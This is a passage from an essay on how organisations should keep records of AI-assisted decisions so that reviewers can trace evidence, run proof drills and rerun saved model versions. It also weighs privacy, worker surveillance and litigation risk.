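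Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful fields contain applicants' documents and customers' words. Solozobov recommends storing personal details as hashes. A reviewer who already has an applicant's job contract could use its hash to confirm that the software received that exact file. But she could not recover the contract from the hash, so a bank that kept only the hash would have lost the evidence. Hashes also protect short facts such as birth dates poorly unless the bank adds a secret value, because a computer can try all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century almost instantly.

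It is better to leave the originals in the case file, restrict access to them, and put a link and a hash in the decision record. The Regulatory Review's essay also permits redactions and summaries if a reviewer can still trace the evidence. The organisation should delete the material on a fixed date unless someone has disputed the decision. In that case, it should keep evidence such as OQ's score until a court has examined it.

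Employees also have privacy interests, since a record of what Reid opened and when shows how she works. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and want organisations to record who reads the logs. A retailer that used opening times to reward its fastest staff would encourage the hasty approvals it was trying to detect.

Company lawyers may object that any record can end up in court. Diamond and Sheridan note that the documents in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) were not privileged even though a lawyer later received them. In the grants case, Fox's spreadsheet helped the other side win.

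Destroying the evidence is risky too, as the brokerage fines show, and good records can help a defendant. Complete records from Workday's customers, for example, could settle how many of the applicants suing Workday had been scored by its AI. But a company whose tool discriminates would be safer in court without such records. Voluntary record-keeping will therefore be weakest where outsiders most need it, which is a good reason to require it by law.

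### Paperwork, drills and the scope of the duty

Nobody will read 10,000 records a day, so keeping records does not by itself ensure oversight. Proof drills take little effort and show whether the records are usable, provided the regulator picks the case, since a firm would pick one with tidy records. The organisation must also be able to list the cases that involved AI, which police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not do.

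If a tenth of a firm's records are unusable, a single random drill has a 10% chance of finding one, while 22 drills have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The essay treats a failed drill as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

A firm can also pass a drill after making a terrible decision. The heater record would pass easily, although the retailer ignored a dangerous plug. Someone still has to judge what the file shows and have the power to act on it. It is not yet known whether keeping such records makes organisations behave better, and Ojewale and colleagues leave that question to future experiments.

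The duty also needs a defined scope. The essay offers its counterfactual threshold for an "AI-influenced" case only to decide when a drill applies. The threshold would work badly as a legal test because, after a year with the tool, the retailer no longer has an ordinary process to compare with. A firm could also decide that a complaint would have ranked low anyway and keep no record of it, so nobody could check that judgment.

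Applying the record-keeping duty to each use of AI would be simpler. If a tool's output can change who gets a loan, an interview or an urgent reply, the organisation would record every case the tool handles, with more detail where a mistake could do more harm. Spell-checkers would be exempt. Some tools, such as a file sorter that only labels documents, would still be hard to classify.

### Rerunning a saved model

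An investigator who has the inputs and the version of the system that was in use can change one thing and run the case again. A retailer that runs its own model can save a copy of each version. A large language model may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the retailer needs only one copy of each version, however many complaints it receives. If the retailer rents the model, it may have only a version name, such as "build 4.2", and the provider may have retired that version before anyone complains. If the model looked anything up, the investigator also needs the results it received, because the same search may return something else a year later.

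Chernov's ten successful re-derivations don't show that this works for language models, since his prototype applied fixed rules. A language model can give different answers to the same question, partly because its software often chooses words with some randomness. The investigator therefore has to compare rates. Suppose she runs the heater complaint 20 times and it scores below 60 in 17 runs. She removes the sentence about the refund, runs it another 20 times, and it scores below 60 in only 4. The refund sentence probably led the model to give too little weight to the plug. With one run of each version, she could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

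A retailer that can't keep the model can run such tests while it still has access. For a random sample of complaints, it could rerun the model on the same day with one detail removed or changed, and store both results. It would have to guess which details will matter later, but some are predictable, such as an applicant's name or a missing document.

The investigator can't rerun Reid's decision, because Reid now knows that the plug melted and will notice the second sentence if someone shows her the email again.
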